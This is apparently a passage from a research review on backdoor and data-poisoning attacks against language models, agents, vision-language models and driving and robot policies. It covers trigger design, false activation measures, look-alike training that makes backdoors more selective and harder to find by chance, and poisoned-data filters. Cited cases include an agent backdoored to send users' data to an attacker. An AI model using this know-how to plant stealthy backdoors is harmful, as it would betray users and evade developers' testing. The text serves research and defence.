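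### Ordinary inputs and near misses

Most papers do not test near misses. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports two numbers for each poisoned model, attack success rate and clean accuracy. Clean accuracy, the share of prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly, is about 88%. The backdoor makes the model agree with a user's wrong suggestion, so if it sometimes fired without the trigger, those answers would be hard to notice among the roughly 12% that the model gets wrong anyway.

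Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, define clean accuracy more usefully. For a backdoor that makes a language model switch from English to German, it is the share of outputs generated without the trigger in which the model does not switch. Subtracting it from one gives the false activation rate on ordinary inputs. They also report near-trigger accuracy, the same measurement on prompts containing a different but similar-looking trigger.

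Near-trigger accuracy stayed high in their experiments, both for the language switch and for a second backdoor that made a fine-tuned Llama model comply with harmful requests. A text backdoor therefore doesn't have to be as loose as those Yang and colleagues built. The design of the training data may have helped. For every harmful request that had the trigger and a harmful answer, the fine-tuning set contained one that had no trigger and was refused. This teaches the model not to comply with a harmful request when the trigger is absent, but it does not directly teach it to reject similar triggers. The result also depends on how closely the near misses resemble the trigger, which the test designer chooses.

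*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026), a study of tool-using agents, shows how much the choice of test inputs matters. Zhang and Pei fine-tuned three open language models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each trigger consists of one to five ordinary words from a particular field, such as livestreaming or dementia care, which can appear anywhere in a question. When all the words are present, the agent retrieves the user's stored data and sends it to the attacker's server. The backdoors worked on more than 94% of triggered questions in every configuration.

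One test of false activation used 5,000 general-purpose queries from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. Backdoors with one-word triggers fired falsely on 0.8% to 1.2% of the queries, depending on the model. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 0.3% with two-word triggers, and to 0.1% with five-word triggers.

Longer triggers clearly misfire less on general queries, but general queries are a poor test of near misses, where only some of the trigger words appear. Zhang and Pei picked words that are more than ten times as common in the target field as on the general web, so a collection of everyday instructions will contain few of them. The attacker advertises the model as an assistant for that field, so its real users often mention one or another of the trigger words. The clean examples that Zhang and Pei mixed into the training data contained no trigger words, so the agent was not trained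 to ignore one word when the other was missing. For a livestreamer, the actual misfire rate with a two-word trigger could be far above 0.3%. Questions from the same field containing exactly one of the two words would have been a much better test.

Chen and colleagues looked at a different part of the problem, the frequency with which their triggers occur by chance. In recordings of real American traffic from 2005 and 2006, two cars passed another simultaneously in 0.13% of all passing events, or about one in 770. Their two more complicated triggers came out at 0.10% and 0.065%, although they had no natural denominator for those and reused the one for passing. (An accidental appearance of the true trigger could expose the backdoor too, but it is not a false activation.)

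These figures support the claim that the trigger is rare, but they don't show that the backdoor would rarely fire. Without look-alike training, the policy might also swerve whenever a single car passes, which is far more common than two passing at once. Such a policy would probably fail quickly on a motorway.

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) calls false positives inevitable for any backdoor in open-world use. To limit them, the attack uses triggers that differ enough from harmless patterns in the original images. The difference must score above 0.15 on LPIPS, which compares two images by how a neural network represents them. This is a sensible precaution, but patterns that differ by this measure may still affect the lane detector similarly. Only a test on the poisoned detector would show whether they do.

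### Task failure as a proxy

For a robot or a car, researchers often count failed episodes rather than wrong actions. To test near misses, Chen and colleagues used a program that scores how closely the other cars' movements match the definition of the trigger, where a positive score means a match. They replayed manoeuvres that scored −15 or lower in front of policies trained without look-alikes, and counted the episodes in which the car did not reach its destination.

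When the trigger was two passing cars, near misses of that trigger made the policy fail in every episode on all three maps. When the trigger was one car passing and another overtaking, near misses made the policy fail in 78% to 89% of episodes. On the easiest map, near misses of the first trigger cut the average reward from 373 to 9, almost as low as the 7 that the true trigger produced.

These effects are large enough that the exact definition of failure hardly matters, but it would matter if they were smaller. Cars also fail for reasons other than the backdoor, and Chen and colleagues' clean policy failed in 23% of episodes on the medium map and 18% on the hard one. Counting failures can also miss activations, since a car may swerve briefly and still arrive. Counting the target action directly would avoid both problems, if the action is unusual enough to recognise.

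The cutoff of −15 excludes manoeuvres scoring between −15 and 0, which are not the trigger but resemble it more closely than anything in the test. The failure rates therefore describe events that are moderately similar to the trigger.

### Exclusivity: how far a trigger can change

The measures so far depend on a list of near misses that somebody has drawn up. Qiu and colleagues instead ask how much the trigger can change before the backdoor stops working. For one triggered image, their exclusivity score is

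Excl = 1 − (‖δmax‖ / ‖δb‖)^((tmax − tmin) · √N)

where

- δmax is the largest change to the trigger that still activates the backdoor;
- δb is the largest change possible, which moves every pixel of the trigger to whichever end of the permitted range is farther from its original value;
- ‖ ‖ is the size of a change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes;
- tmin and tmax are the lowest and highest values that a trigger pixel can take;
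- N is the number of pixels in the trigger.

The exponent adjusts for triggers of different sizes and value ranges. A backdoor's score is the average over 100 triggered images. A score of 0 means that the backdoor still works after even the largest possible change, and a score of 1 means that only the original trigger activates it.

Qiu and colleagues applied the measure to BadNet, an early attack that stamps a fixed patch on images. With a patch of six by six random pixels, exclusivity was close to 0, meaning that almost any pattern in the right place could be made to trigger the backdoor. Look-alike training raised exclusivity to between 84% and 87%.

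Those percentages are easy to misread because the exponent gives high scores even to backdoors that tolerate large changes. For a patch of 36 pixels with values between 0 and 1, the exponent is 6. If the backdoor survives a change half as large as the maximum, its exclusivity is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98%. If it survives 90% of the maximum, the score is 47%, and at 99% it is 6%. A backdoor with an exclusivity of 85% still tolerates some change that is 73% as large as the maximum.

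Nobody can calculate δmax exactly for a large network, so Qiu and colleagues search for it. Their algorithm changes the trigger as much as it can while keeping the network's output on the target label. If the search stops too early, it underestimates δmax and makes the backdoor look more exclusive than it is.

The score also records only the most distant variant that activates the backdoor, not how many variants do or how often a camera would encounter one. A search program can construct patterns that never occur in a street or a kitchen, so a defender can probably learn more from exclusivity about the chance of finding a substitute trigger by search than about the chance of accidental activation.

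### What a clean model does with the same inputs

A high rate of the attacker's behaviour does not prove that a model has a backdoor. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained text classifiers on clean data, then tested them on inputs with triggers that were absent from training. Some triggers were inserted words, and others were a writing style or sentence structure that the attacker applies by using a program to rewrite the whole text.

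| Trigger | Task | Classifier | Clean model gives the target label | Poisoned model gives the target label | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | film reviews | BERT | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |
| Sentence structure | film reviews | BERT | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
| Sentence structure | film reviews | LSTM, an older type of network | 47.6% | 93.1% | 45.5 |
| Style of poetry | film reviews | BERT | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 |
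| Style of song lyrics | hate speech | BERT | 90.8% | 90.9% | 0.2 |

In the last row, the backdoor contributes almost nothing to the 90.9% attack success rate. The rate is high mainly because the classifier misclassifies song lyrics even without the trigger, so a paper that reported only this rate would overstate the backdoor's effect.

Shen and colleagues found two reasons for this. Rewriting can produce text so unlike the training data that any model is likely to get it wrong. They estimated that 21% of the film reviews rewritten as poetry were of this kind. Rewriting can also change the meaning so that the target label becomes correct, and a right answer is then counted as an attack.

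They propose the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

ASRD = |ASR(poisoned model) − ASR(clean model)|

The backdoor's effect on triggered inputs is the backdoored model's rate of target outputs minus a clean model's rate on the same inputs. The same subtraction works for false activations if the inputs are near misses. When Yang and colleagues inserted the fragment about friends, the backdoored classifier gave the target label 94.4% of the time and the clean one 6.9%, so the backdoor accounts for about 87.5 percentage points. For the cinema fragment, the difference is 33.8 points. Chen and colleagues report how often their clean policy fails in ordinary traffic, but that is the wrong baseline for the near misses, because being overtaken may be harder to handle than ordinary driving.

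Comparison with a clean agent matters more for some target behaviours than for others. A clean agent has practically no reason to send a user's details to the server that Zhang and Pei control, so nearly every such event must come from the backdoor. But in the driving-game experiment by Kalra and colleagues, the baseline for pressing the gas is 30.8%, so a press may not come from the backdoor.

The formula has two weaknesses when the rates are low. It takes the absolute value, so a poisoned model that shows the behaviour less often than the clean one also gets a positive score. It also compares only totals, so if the clean and poisoned models each swerve in 5% of episodes, but in different ones, the difference is zero even though the poisoned model has new failures. Running both models on the same inputs and listing where they disagree would reveal these failures. Training several clean models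 would help show how much disagreement to expect without poisoning, since even two clean models will disagree to some extent.

### From a rate to a risk

A false activation rate per decision can look negligible and still be disastrous for a policy. Suppose a backdoor misfires on 0.1% of decisions and an episode has 1,000 of them. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one misfire is

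1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

In practice, decisions are not independent, because consecutive camera images are almost identical and a policy that misfires on one will probably misfire on the next. In an extreme case, the episode consists of 20 stretches of 50 decisions, and the backdoor misfires either throughout a stretch or not at all. If the rate per decision is still 0.1%, the episode has only 20 independent chances of a misfire, and the probability of at least one falls to 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%.

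The average number of misfiring decisions is one per episode in both cases, but correlated misfires come 50 at a time in a few episodes. That is likely to be worse for the robot, because Gong and colleagues found that the trigger did more harm when it appeared continuously than when its appearances were scattered. Misfires can also be correlated across episodes. If the look-alike is a floor tile in one corridor, the robot may fail there every day and nowhere else.

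A rate per episode avoids most of this trouble and is easier to interpret. If a backdoor misfires in 1% of episodes, a tester who runs 100 independent episodes has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing it misfire at least once. If it misfires in 0.1% of episodes, the chance is about 10%.

A test without misfires only puts an upper limit on the misfire rate. If none occur in n episodes, the 95% upper confidence limit p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which makes p roughly 3/n. In the main tests on the easiest map, where Chen and colleagues used an offline learning algorithm called COptiDICE, the poisoned policies reached their destination in all 100 trigger-free episodes. That result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

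Even then, the limit holds only if the test episodes resemble those in deployment. Three thousand runs in one laboratory provide little information about the false trigger rate in a warehouse with different flooring.

Testing with deliberate near misses takes far fewer episodes than waiting for them to occur. If a look-alike appears in one episode in 1,000 and activates the backdoor 90% of the time, a tester who waits for it needs about 3,300 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a misfire, while one who places it in the scene needs two. But the tester has to know what to place there. The false triggered rate, near-trigger accuracy and exclusivity all depend on the true trigger, which the attacker knows and the policy's owner does not. In practice these measures are useful to attackers and to researchers who plant their own backdoors, but an owner without a suspected trigger has to rely on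 varied ordinary testing.

### False activations and false alarms

Papers, including Zhang and Pei's, often use "false positive rate" for the false activation rate, which is how often a poisoned policy's backdoor misfires. The same phrase commonly refers to the false alarm rate of a defender's detector, which can be measured even when no policy has a backdoor. The two are easy to confuse when a paper discusses both.

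Suppose a poisoned robot completes 10,000 episodes in which the trigger never appears. The backdoor misfires in 10 of them, so its false activation rate is 0.1%. A monitor flags 200 episodes, including 8 of those 10. Those 8 flags are correct, because the robot was carrying out the attacker's behaviour. The other 192 are false alarms, which gives a false alarm rate of 1.9% across the 9,990 normal episodes. If the attacker makes the backdoor respond more precisely to its trigger, the false activation rate falls and the monitor has fewer misfires to catch, but the 192 false alarms remain.

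## What does training on look-alike inputs change, and what does it cost?

An attacker can reduce a backdoor's false activations by adding look-alike inputs to the training data with their correct labels or actions. This trains the model to behave normally on inputs that only resemble the trigger. Several studies have cut false activations sharply this way, often with little loss of attack success. The improvement is most reliable for the kinds of look-alike included in training, and much less certain for others.

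### How look-alikes move the boundary

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from those recorded in the training data. For a backdoored classifier, Qiu and colleagues add up the loss over three sets of examples:

L = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + Σ ℓ(f(xₜ), yₜ) + Σ ℓ(f(xₗ), y)

The sums run over the clean, triggered and look-alike examples, in that order. Here f is the network, ℓ is the penalty on a single example, y is the correct label and yₜ is the attacker's label. An ordinary poisoned dataset contains only clean and triggered examples, so the loss rarely penalises a network for reacting to inputs that only resemble the trigger. The look-alike examples add that penalty.

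In behavioural cloning, recorded actions take the place of labels. Chen and colleagues used two cars passing at once as the trigger and a swerve as the attacker's action. Suppose a policy trained without look-alikes gives swerving a probability of 95% and driving on 5%, whether one car passes or two. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the recorded action. A two-car example, recorded with a swerve, adds −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. A one-car look-alike, recorded with the correct action of driving on, adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The one-car examples dominate the loss, so training changes the policy until it responds differently to one car and two.

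In a toy example, a policy swerves when a + b exceeds a threshold, where a is 1 if a car is passing on the left and 0 otherwise, and b is the same for the right. In the clean examples a + b is 0, and in the triggered ones it is 2, so any threshold in between fits the data. A learner that keeps the threshold as far as possible from both groups will choose 1. A single passing car then puts a + b exactly at the threshold, where slight noise determines whether the policy swerves. If the attacker adds one-car examples with normal actions, the same learner moves the threshold to 1.5, and one car no longer triggers the backdoor.

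Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.5 also brings the boundary closer to the trigger. Suppose the sensors partly miss the car on the right, so that b is 0.4 and the sum is 1.4. That would have caused a swerve at the old threshold but doesn't at the new one. This loss of tolerance is likely but not inevitable, because a real network has many more features and may learn one that separates the trigger from its look-alikes by a wide margin.

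Training on look-alikes cannot help when they produce the same observation as the trigger, because the policy has to treat the two alike. If the training data contains equal numbers of each, the loss is lowest when the policy gives the attacker's action a probability of 50%, which leaves the backdoor unreliable on the trigger and still prone to misfire on look-alikes.

The correct labels of the look-alikes also have to vary. Yang and colleagues point out that if all the look-alikes share one label, the network can learn them as the trigger for a second backdoor. The same should hold for a policy. If every one-car example came from a straight road, the policy might learn to drive straight whenever another car passes, even on a bend.

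### Bandanas, words and patches

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of the idea on face recognition in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They photographed ten volunteers with and without everyday objects such as a bandana or sunglasses, and trained networks to identify anyone wearing the trigger object as one particular person. The bandana worked in 98% to 99% of photos, depending on the network. But the volunteers also tried on 26 common accessories, including headbands, hats, masks and scarves, and more than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time.

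The team then added correctly labelled photos of the volunteers in five other bandanas and retrained the networks, which they call false positive training. Misfires on the 26 accessories became much less common but did not stop. Since those accessories were not all bandanas, the benefit seems to have extended somewhat beyond the objects used in training. The team did not report how well the original bandana worked afterwards, so we can't tell whether retraining made it a less reliable trigger.

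Wenger and colleagues also came across look-alike training by accident. Their sunglasses backdoor misfired much less than the bandana one, on about 20% of photos with the 26 accessories, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it. This was because three of the volunteers wore ordinary eyeglasses in the clean photos. After the researchers removed those three people from the data and retrained, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time, and the average activation rate for the other accessories rose above 50%.

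A false activation rate therefore depends on the clean data as well as the attack, so a rate measured on one dataset may not hold on another. Varied clean data, which developers have good reasons to want, can also make a backdoor harder to discover by chance.

Yang and colleagues applied the idea to text. Their backdoor is meant to activate only when three chosen words all appear. For the look-alikes, they inserted each pair of these words without the third and kept the correct label. On five datasets, the average false triggered rate was between 4% and 10%, compared with 55% to 99% for an ordinary sentence trigger. The full trigger still worked at least 95.7% of the time. On film reviews, the false triggered rate was 8.4%. A clean classifier gives the target label to about 6% or 7% of similar inputs, so the backdoor probably accounted for only about two percentage points.

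Training on look-alike inputs may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers also limited training to the numbers that represent the three trigger words inside the network, and they did not test the two changes separately.

The resulting backdoor required all three words, but four differently worded sentences containing them activated it equally well, between 95.7% and 95.8% of the time. An attacker can therefore vary the sentence to avoid suspicion.

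For images, Qiu and colleagues made look-alikes by hiding a random part of the trigger. The table shows how training on them affected exclusivity (higher means a narrower backdoor) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, when only the training data changed.

| Trigger | Exclusivity without look-alikes | Exclusivity with look-alikes | Attack success without | Attack success with |
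|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.0% | 84.6% | 100.0% | 99.98% |
| Faint picture laid over the whole image | 1.0% | 16.2% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Visible pattern generated for each image | 6.2% | 29.7% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| Nearly invisible noise generated for each image | 22.0% | 23.7% | 99.0% | 97.6% |

Only the fixed patch showed the large improvement. The other triggers gained between 2 and 23 percentage points, and the paper's frequently quoted figure of about 85% does not apply to them.

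Even for the patch, the boundary moved less than the exclusivity scores suggest. In a separate check on the same task, Qiu and colleagues give the largest change that the backdoor could survive as 7.76 without look-alikes and 6.68 with them, a reduction of only 14%. The exponent in the exclusivity formula turns this modest difference into a jump from 0% to about 85%. (The backdoor here survives a change 86% as large as the maximum, more than the 73% calculated earlier for a patch of 36 pixels, probably because each pixel in a colour image has three values, which raises the exponent.)

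Exclusivity was also higher when the look-alikes resembled the trigger more closely. It was 58% with new random patterns of the same kind, 80% with noisy copies of the trigger and 85% with partly hidden copies. The less of the trigger the researchers hid, the higher exclusivity was. An attacker who also controls training can add a loss term that pulls the network's internal representations of triggered examples towards the target class and those of look-alikes towards their own classes. For the patch, this raised exclusivity only from 84.6% to 87.1%, so an attacker who only contributes data can get most of the benefit.

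### Two cars or one

The most detailed test on a policy is the driving study by Chen and colleagues, which uses offline reinforcement learning in the MetaDrive simulator. The policy receives the car's speed and heading, directions to its destination, and laser-measured distances to its surroundings. It controls the steering, throttle and brakes to reach the destination without crashing.

The attacker needs many examples of the trigger, and many events that resemble it without matching it. Writing out every car's path by hand would take too long, so the team let rule-driven cars perform the manoeuvres from different starting positions and at different speeds. A program then compared each run with a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. For two passing cars, the formula is

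Φ = F[t₁, t₂] reach₁ ∧ F[t₁, t₂] reach₂

F means "at some moment in this period", reach₁ means that car 1 is inside its target area, and ∧ means "and". Both cars must therefore reach their target areas, which are in lanes beside the victim's car, within the set time.

The program returns a score instead of a yes or no. In the standard scoring of such formulas, "at some moment" takes a car's highest score over the period, and "and" takes the lower of the two cars' scores. If car 1 reaches its area and scores 0.3 but car 2 stays far behind and scores −20, the whole event scores −20. The team kept events with positive scores as triggers and those scoring −15 or less as look-alikes. When a run scored in between, the attacker's program kept adjusting positions and speeds.

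In the triggered examples, the team replaced the victim's action with a sudden left turn and falsified the reward. The look-alikes kept the correct actions. The team poisoned 10% of trajectories and added an equal number of look-alikes. They trained policies with and without the look-alikes and tested each over 100 trajectories per condition. The results below are for the trigger of two passing cars. The labels "medium" and "hard" switch places between the paper's tables, so the maps are identified here by the average reward a clean policy earned on them.

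| Clean policy's reward on the map | Failures on look-alikes, trained without them | Failures on look-alikes, trained with them | Reward on look-alikes, trained without them | Reward on look-alikes, trained with them | Clean policy's failures in ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 388 (easy) | 100% | 0% | 9 | 368 | 0% |
| 319 | 100% | 11% | 45 | 303 | 23% |
| 267 | 100% | 9% | 50 | 258 | 18% |

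When the trigger was one car passing and another overtaking, training on look-alikes cut the failure rate on them from 78% to 10% on the map where clean policies earned a reward of 319, and from 82% to 13% on the map where clean policies earned 267. On the easy map, it raised the reward on look-alikes from 12 to 356.

Training on look-alikes did not measurably weaken the attack. Two passing cars made the policy fail in every episode on all three maps, whether or not the training data included look-alikes. In ordinary driving, the earnings of policies trained with and without look-alikes differed by less than 5 points.

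The remaining failures, in 9% to 13% of episodes, may not be misfires, because clean policies fail more often than that in ordinary driving on the same maps. But that comparison is unfair, because the episodes with look-alikes were presumably easier in some other way. On the map where clean policies earned 267, the poisoned policy trained with look-alikes failed in 33% of ordinary episodes but only 9% of episodes with look-alikes, a gap too large to be chance with 100 episodes each.

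The policy may also have seen the test events during training. Chen and colleagues recorded the starting positions and speeds that produced look-alikes and replayed them in the test, but they do not say whether they kept these set-ups out of training. If the same set-ups appeared in both, the near-zero failure rate shows only that the policy learned those events, and it might still misfire on others.

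Without the code, it is also hard to know how many one-car examples the policy saw. The paper presents the one-car case as the reason for using look-alikes, and one passing car should qualify if the program scores the two cars together. But the printed algorithm accepts a look-alike only if every attacking car scores below −15, which would exclude an event in which one car passes correctly and the other stays away.

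Look-alike training failed in one experiment. The researchers added look-alikes in which cars passed at speeds other than the intended 60 mph, but the backdoor still responded to a wide range of speeds. They don't explain why. A likely reason is that the policy observes the distances to other cars at a single moment and not their speeds. A car at 60 mph and a car at 40 mph can produce the same distances, and no amount of training can make a backdoor distinguish situations that give the policy the same observation.

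### Triggers with several parts

An attacker may combine a phrase in the instruction with a pattern in the camera image, hoping that the two will rarely occur together by chance. This reduces false triggering only if the model learns to require both parts, and training does not teach it to do so when every poisoned example contains both.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested whether part of a trigger could activate a backdoor in two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. About 1% of the training examples contained a trigger that combined text with an image pattern. None of the attacks in the main comparison of partial triggers used extra examples to discourage activation by one part. In the simplest attack, both the full trigger and the text alone made LLaVA refuse to answer 100% of the time, while the image pattern alone never did. The results were similar for attacks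 meant to add unwanted text to an answer or make the model comply with harmful requests.

The image part mattered more when the attack targeted visual content. With a method called Dual-Key, which optimises the image pattern, the attacker tried to make LLaVA describe one object as another. This worked 36.4% of the time with both parts, 22.6% with the text alone and 9.7% with the image alone. The model used both parts here, but the attack was much weaker.

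In the refusal attack, LLaVA never refused when both the text and image parts of the trigger were absent, so a test on ordinary inputs would have missed the problem. The benchmark's developers tried adding negative samples with only one part to strengthen the link between text and image, but they still describe making effective use of the image part as an open challenge.

Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, trained robot policies on partial triggers. They mainly used SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, with recordings of a robot arm doing two tasks, sorting cubes and picking up a brick. The attacker poisoned 20% of the demonstrations. In the cross-modal version of the attack, the trigger combines a false reading of the arm's joint positions with a noise pattern in the camera image. Somewhat more than half of the frames in the poisoned demonstrations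 paired the full trigger with a malicious action, and the rest paired only one part of it with the original action.

Each policy was tested on 100 recorded frames that it had not seen in training. An attack counted as successful if the policy's first predicted action was close to the malicious one. On cube sorting, the full trigger succeeded 79% of the time and partial triggers never did. On the brick task, the full trigger succeeded 43% of the time, and the reported rate for partial triggers was 46%.

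Requiring two parts gained the backdoor nothing on the brick task. The nearly equal rates suggest that the policy reacted to one part and largely ignored the other, even though the training data contained examples meant to prevent this. Syeda and Elmahallawy do not explain why the same method worked on one task and not the other. Attack success on the brick task was also erratic at other poisoning rates: 41% with 10% of demonstrations poisoned, 15% with 15%, 43% with both 20% and 25%, and 80% with 30%. The study does not show how much results vary between repeated training runs, so the failure may be typical of the method or the result of a bad run.

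The 0% result on cube sorting shows only that a weak look-alike did not activate the finished backdoor, because the researchers tested the image part alone with a half-strength version of the noise pattern. In a variant that used one full-strength pattern instead, the image part alone activated the backdoor 12% of the time. The researchers also never trained a policy without partial triggers for comparison, so the result does not show how much the look-alike training contributed.

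Two other versions of the attack use a tag at the end of the written instruction. One tag activates the backdoor and another suppresses it. In the simpler version, the trigger is just the activating tag and the false joint reading. Half of the poisoned demonstrations contain this trigger and a malicious action. The other half are look-alikes, which differ from the trigger only in having the suppressing tag, and they show the correct action.

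This contrast worked well for the tags used in training. The attack succeeded 67% of the time on cube sorting and 66% on the brick task. With the suppressing tag, it never succeeded, and the robot's predicted action was close to normal 95% of the time on cube sorting and 86% on the brick task.

On cube sorting, three other tags that had not appeared in training activated the backdoor 48%, 32% and 10% of the time when the false joint reading was present. Natural phrases with a similar meaning never activated it. The policy seems to have learned to react to the tag's format more than its meaning, with an exception for the one suppressing tag in its training data.

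The false activation rate also does not capture all disruption. When the policy received the false joint reading without any tag, it never produced the malicious action, so its false activation rate was 0%. But its predicted action was close to normal only 24% of the time. The false reading might disturb an unpoisoned policy just as much, and the study does not include that comparison. Even so, an operator would probably notice a robot that behaves strangely in about three out of four cases, whether or not its movement matches the attacker's target.

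The most demanding version requires the joint reading, the image pattern and the activating tag all at once. Syeda and Elmahallawy trained it on all six partial combinations and on the suppressing tag. The full trigger succeeded 71% of the time on cube sorting and 63% on the brick task, and none of the six partial combinations activated the backdoor on either task. This is the study's strongest result, but the description of the training data is unclear. It lists combinations that include the tag, then says the partial examples omit it. If the tests also omitted it, some of the zero activation rates would be trivial.

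The researchers repeated the attacks on OpenVLA, a larger model, in four sets of simulated tasks. The two versions with tags succeeded 24% to 50% of the time, and with the suppressing tag the malicious action appeared in at most 3% of cases. OpenVLA does not take joint readings as a separate input, so the false reading became part of the written instruction. The results therefore support the use of tags but provide little information about combining senses. In a demonstration on a physical arm, the researchers scripted the movements instead of using a poisoned policy.

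### More data to insert

Look-alikes are extra records that an attacker has to produce and get into the dataset. In the driving study, they doubled the number of inserted trajectories. In the text experiment by Yang and colleagues, the settings imply about six look-alikes for every triggered example if both labels are equally common. Someone who contributes a few demonstrations to a shared dataset has to hide these extra records, but an attacker who supplies a finished model, as in the text experiment, does not.

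The number of possible partial triggers also grows quickly. A trigger with n parts has 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete versions, which is 2 for two parts, 6 for three and 14 for four. Yang and colleagues limited the number by training only on versions with one word missing. That is reasonable if a backdoor that does not fire on two of its three trigger words also does not fire on just one, which is likely but not guaranteed.

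Adding look-alikes does not always require inserting more data in total. Qiu and colleagues divided a fixed number of inserted images equally between triggered images and look-alikes. With the patch trigger, the two together made up 1% of the training images, and the attack still succeeded 99.98% of the time. When a trigger is easy to learn, the attacker can apparently replace half of the triggered images with look-alikes and still succeed.

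It is still unclear whether look-alikes make a poisoned dataset easier to recognise, because none of these studies compared how often inspectors or filters find the poison with and without them. Look-alikes have correct labels and actions, so someone checking for wrong answers would have no reason to flag them. But they also add more copies of an unusual object or pattern, which someone looking for repetition could notice.

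### A backdoor that is harder to learn

Several experiments measured a loss of attack success. The clearest example is the cube-sorting test by Syeda and Elmahallawy, who varied the share of partial-trigger frames in the poisoned demonstrations. As that share rose from 25% to 60%, attack success fell from 86% to 70%. Partial triggers never activated the backdoor at any share tested, so the additional look-alikes reduced attack success without any measured reduction in false triggering. Having fewer frames with the full trigger may explain part of the loss.

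Chen and colleagues found a smaller loss when the look-alikes came closer to the trigger. Moving the cutoff from −15 to −10 reduced the failure rate with the true trigger from 100% to 91% for two passing cars and to 90% for the overtaking trigger. They suggest that the policy confuses very similar events that call for opposite actions. They did not report false activations at the new cutoff, so it is unclear what the attacker would gain from the change. The numbers are also open to doubt because, for each of the three triggers, the average deviation from a clean car's path is identical to two decimal places at both cutoffs, which is hard to believe of separately trained policies.

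Making the trigger itself more distinctive is another way to avoid accidental activation, but it similarly weakens the attack. The most complicated trigger in the driving study required one car to brake in front while another overtook. At the same poisoning rate, the policy failed in 90% of episodes with this trigger on the easy map and in 73% and 56% on the other two, compared with 100% for two passing cars. Some of those failures would have happened without the trigger. Chen and colleagues did not test this trigger on look-alikes, although it is the one an attacker would choose for its rarity.

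A selective backdoor may also be easier to lose if the victim trains the model further. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned classifiers on clean data in three tests. In two, the three-word backdoor still worked 94% and almost 100% of the time. In the third, the attacker had used restaurant and business reviews, and the victim fine-tuned on film reviews. The three-word backdoor's success rate fell to 40%, while the ordinary sentence trigger still worked 96% of the time. The researchers think networks memorise a fixed sentence more firmly than a set of separate words. Training on look-alikes may not have caused the drop, because the two backdoors also differed in the kind of trigger and in which parts of the network the attacker trained.

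### A trigger that may fail in ordinary conditions

Attackers who use physical triggers need the backdoor to tolerate some variation in the trigger. Qiu and colleagues argue that a backdoor with very high exclusivity would stop working after even small changes to its trigger. This is plausible because, in the toy policy with two cars, moving the boundary away from the look-alikes moves it closer to the trigger. But the evidence so far doesn't establish how much tolerance is lost.

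Qiu and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to images with the patch trigger. At the highest noise level, attack success fell from 99.98% to 90.5%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 69.8%. They conclude that the backdoor is selective and robust. Noise did reduce attack success less than clean accuracy, but they did not run the same test on a backdoor trained without look-alikes, which might have tolerated noise even better. Random noise is also a poor test of how the backdoor would respond to a patch seen from the side or partly in shadow.

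The driving study has a similar gap, because Chen and colleagues did not compare its results in simulated fog and rain with those of a policy trained without look-alikes. In fog, which removed 5% of the laser readings, two passing cars made the policy fail in 89% of episodes instead of 100%. In rain, which made the road slippery, the rate stayed at 100%. Clean policies also failed more often in both conditions.

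In the robot policies, moving the activating tag from the end of the instruction to the middle reduced attack success from 67% to 52%, and moving it to the beginning reduced it to 20%. Changes in capitalisation and spacing made no difference. A policy trained without the suppressing tag might have been just as sensitive to position, but Syeda and Elmahallawy did not train one for comparison. To measure how look-alikes affect sensitivity to changes in the trigger, researchers would need to train two backdoors on the same triggered examples, only one of them with look-alikes, and then vary the trigger in the ways that a camera or a careless attacker would.

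## Can poisoned data be found before a policy is trained on it?

Poisoned data can sometimes be found before a policy is trained on it. Simple consistency checks can expose careless tampering, and some statistical filters have removed nearly all the poisoned data in standard attacks on image classifiers. The same filters have mostly performed poorly on policies. Many of them also need a network already trained on the suspect data, so the defender trains a throwaway model, uses it to find suspicious records, deletes them and trains again.

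### Checking the records themselves

The easiest check is on the data's provenance. Gong and colleagues recommend that a dataset's owner publish its hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the contents. If a user's download produces the same hash, it is what the owner released. This check exposes a poisoned copy on another site, but it doesn't help if the owner is the attacker, or if a contributor's poisoned episodes were already in the collection when the owner computed the hash.

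A label check tests whether the recorded action makes sense for the observation. It should catch the records in Gong's attack that pair the trigger with the worst available action. It cannot catch the attack by Kalra and colleagues, because every recorded action is the demonstrator's own. Look-alikes pass the check for the same reason. Kalra and colleagues tried no filter on their data, but they did test a patch of random noise, which they expect simple defences to miss more often than a red square. The noise patch produced the target action 80% of the time, compared with 96% for the red square.

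Poisoning can also make records inconsistent with one another. In a log of consecutive steps, the "next state" in one record should equal the "state" in the record after it. *CS-GBA* alters the state, action and reward of selected records but not the next state stored in the record before. If a dataset keeps both fields and the order of the records, comparing them should expose nearly every altered state. An attacker who knew of the check could edit the preceding record too, but that would mean tampering with more of the dataset, and the robot's knee would still appear to jump and return within a step. The paper reports no test of this kind.

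### Unusual values and unusual combinations

An outlier test flags records that lie far from the rest. *CS-GBA* can evade one that looks at a single sensor at a time, but a test of several readings together is harder to evade. A common one uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a record x lies from the mean μ after allowing for the way the readings vary together:

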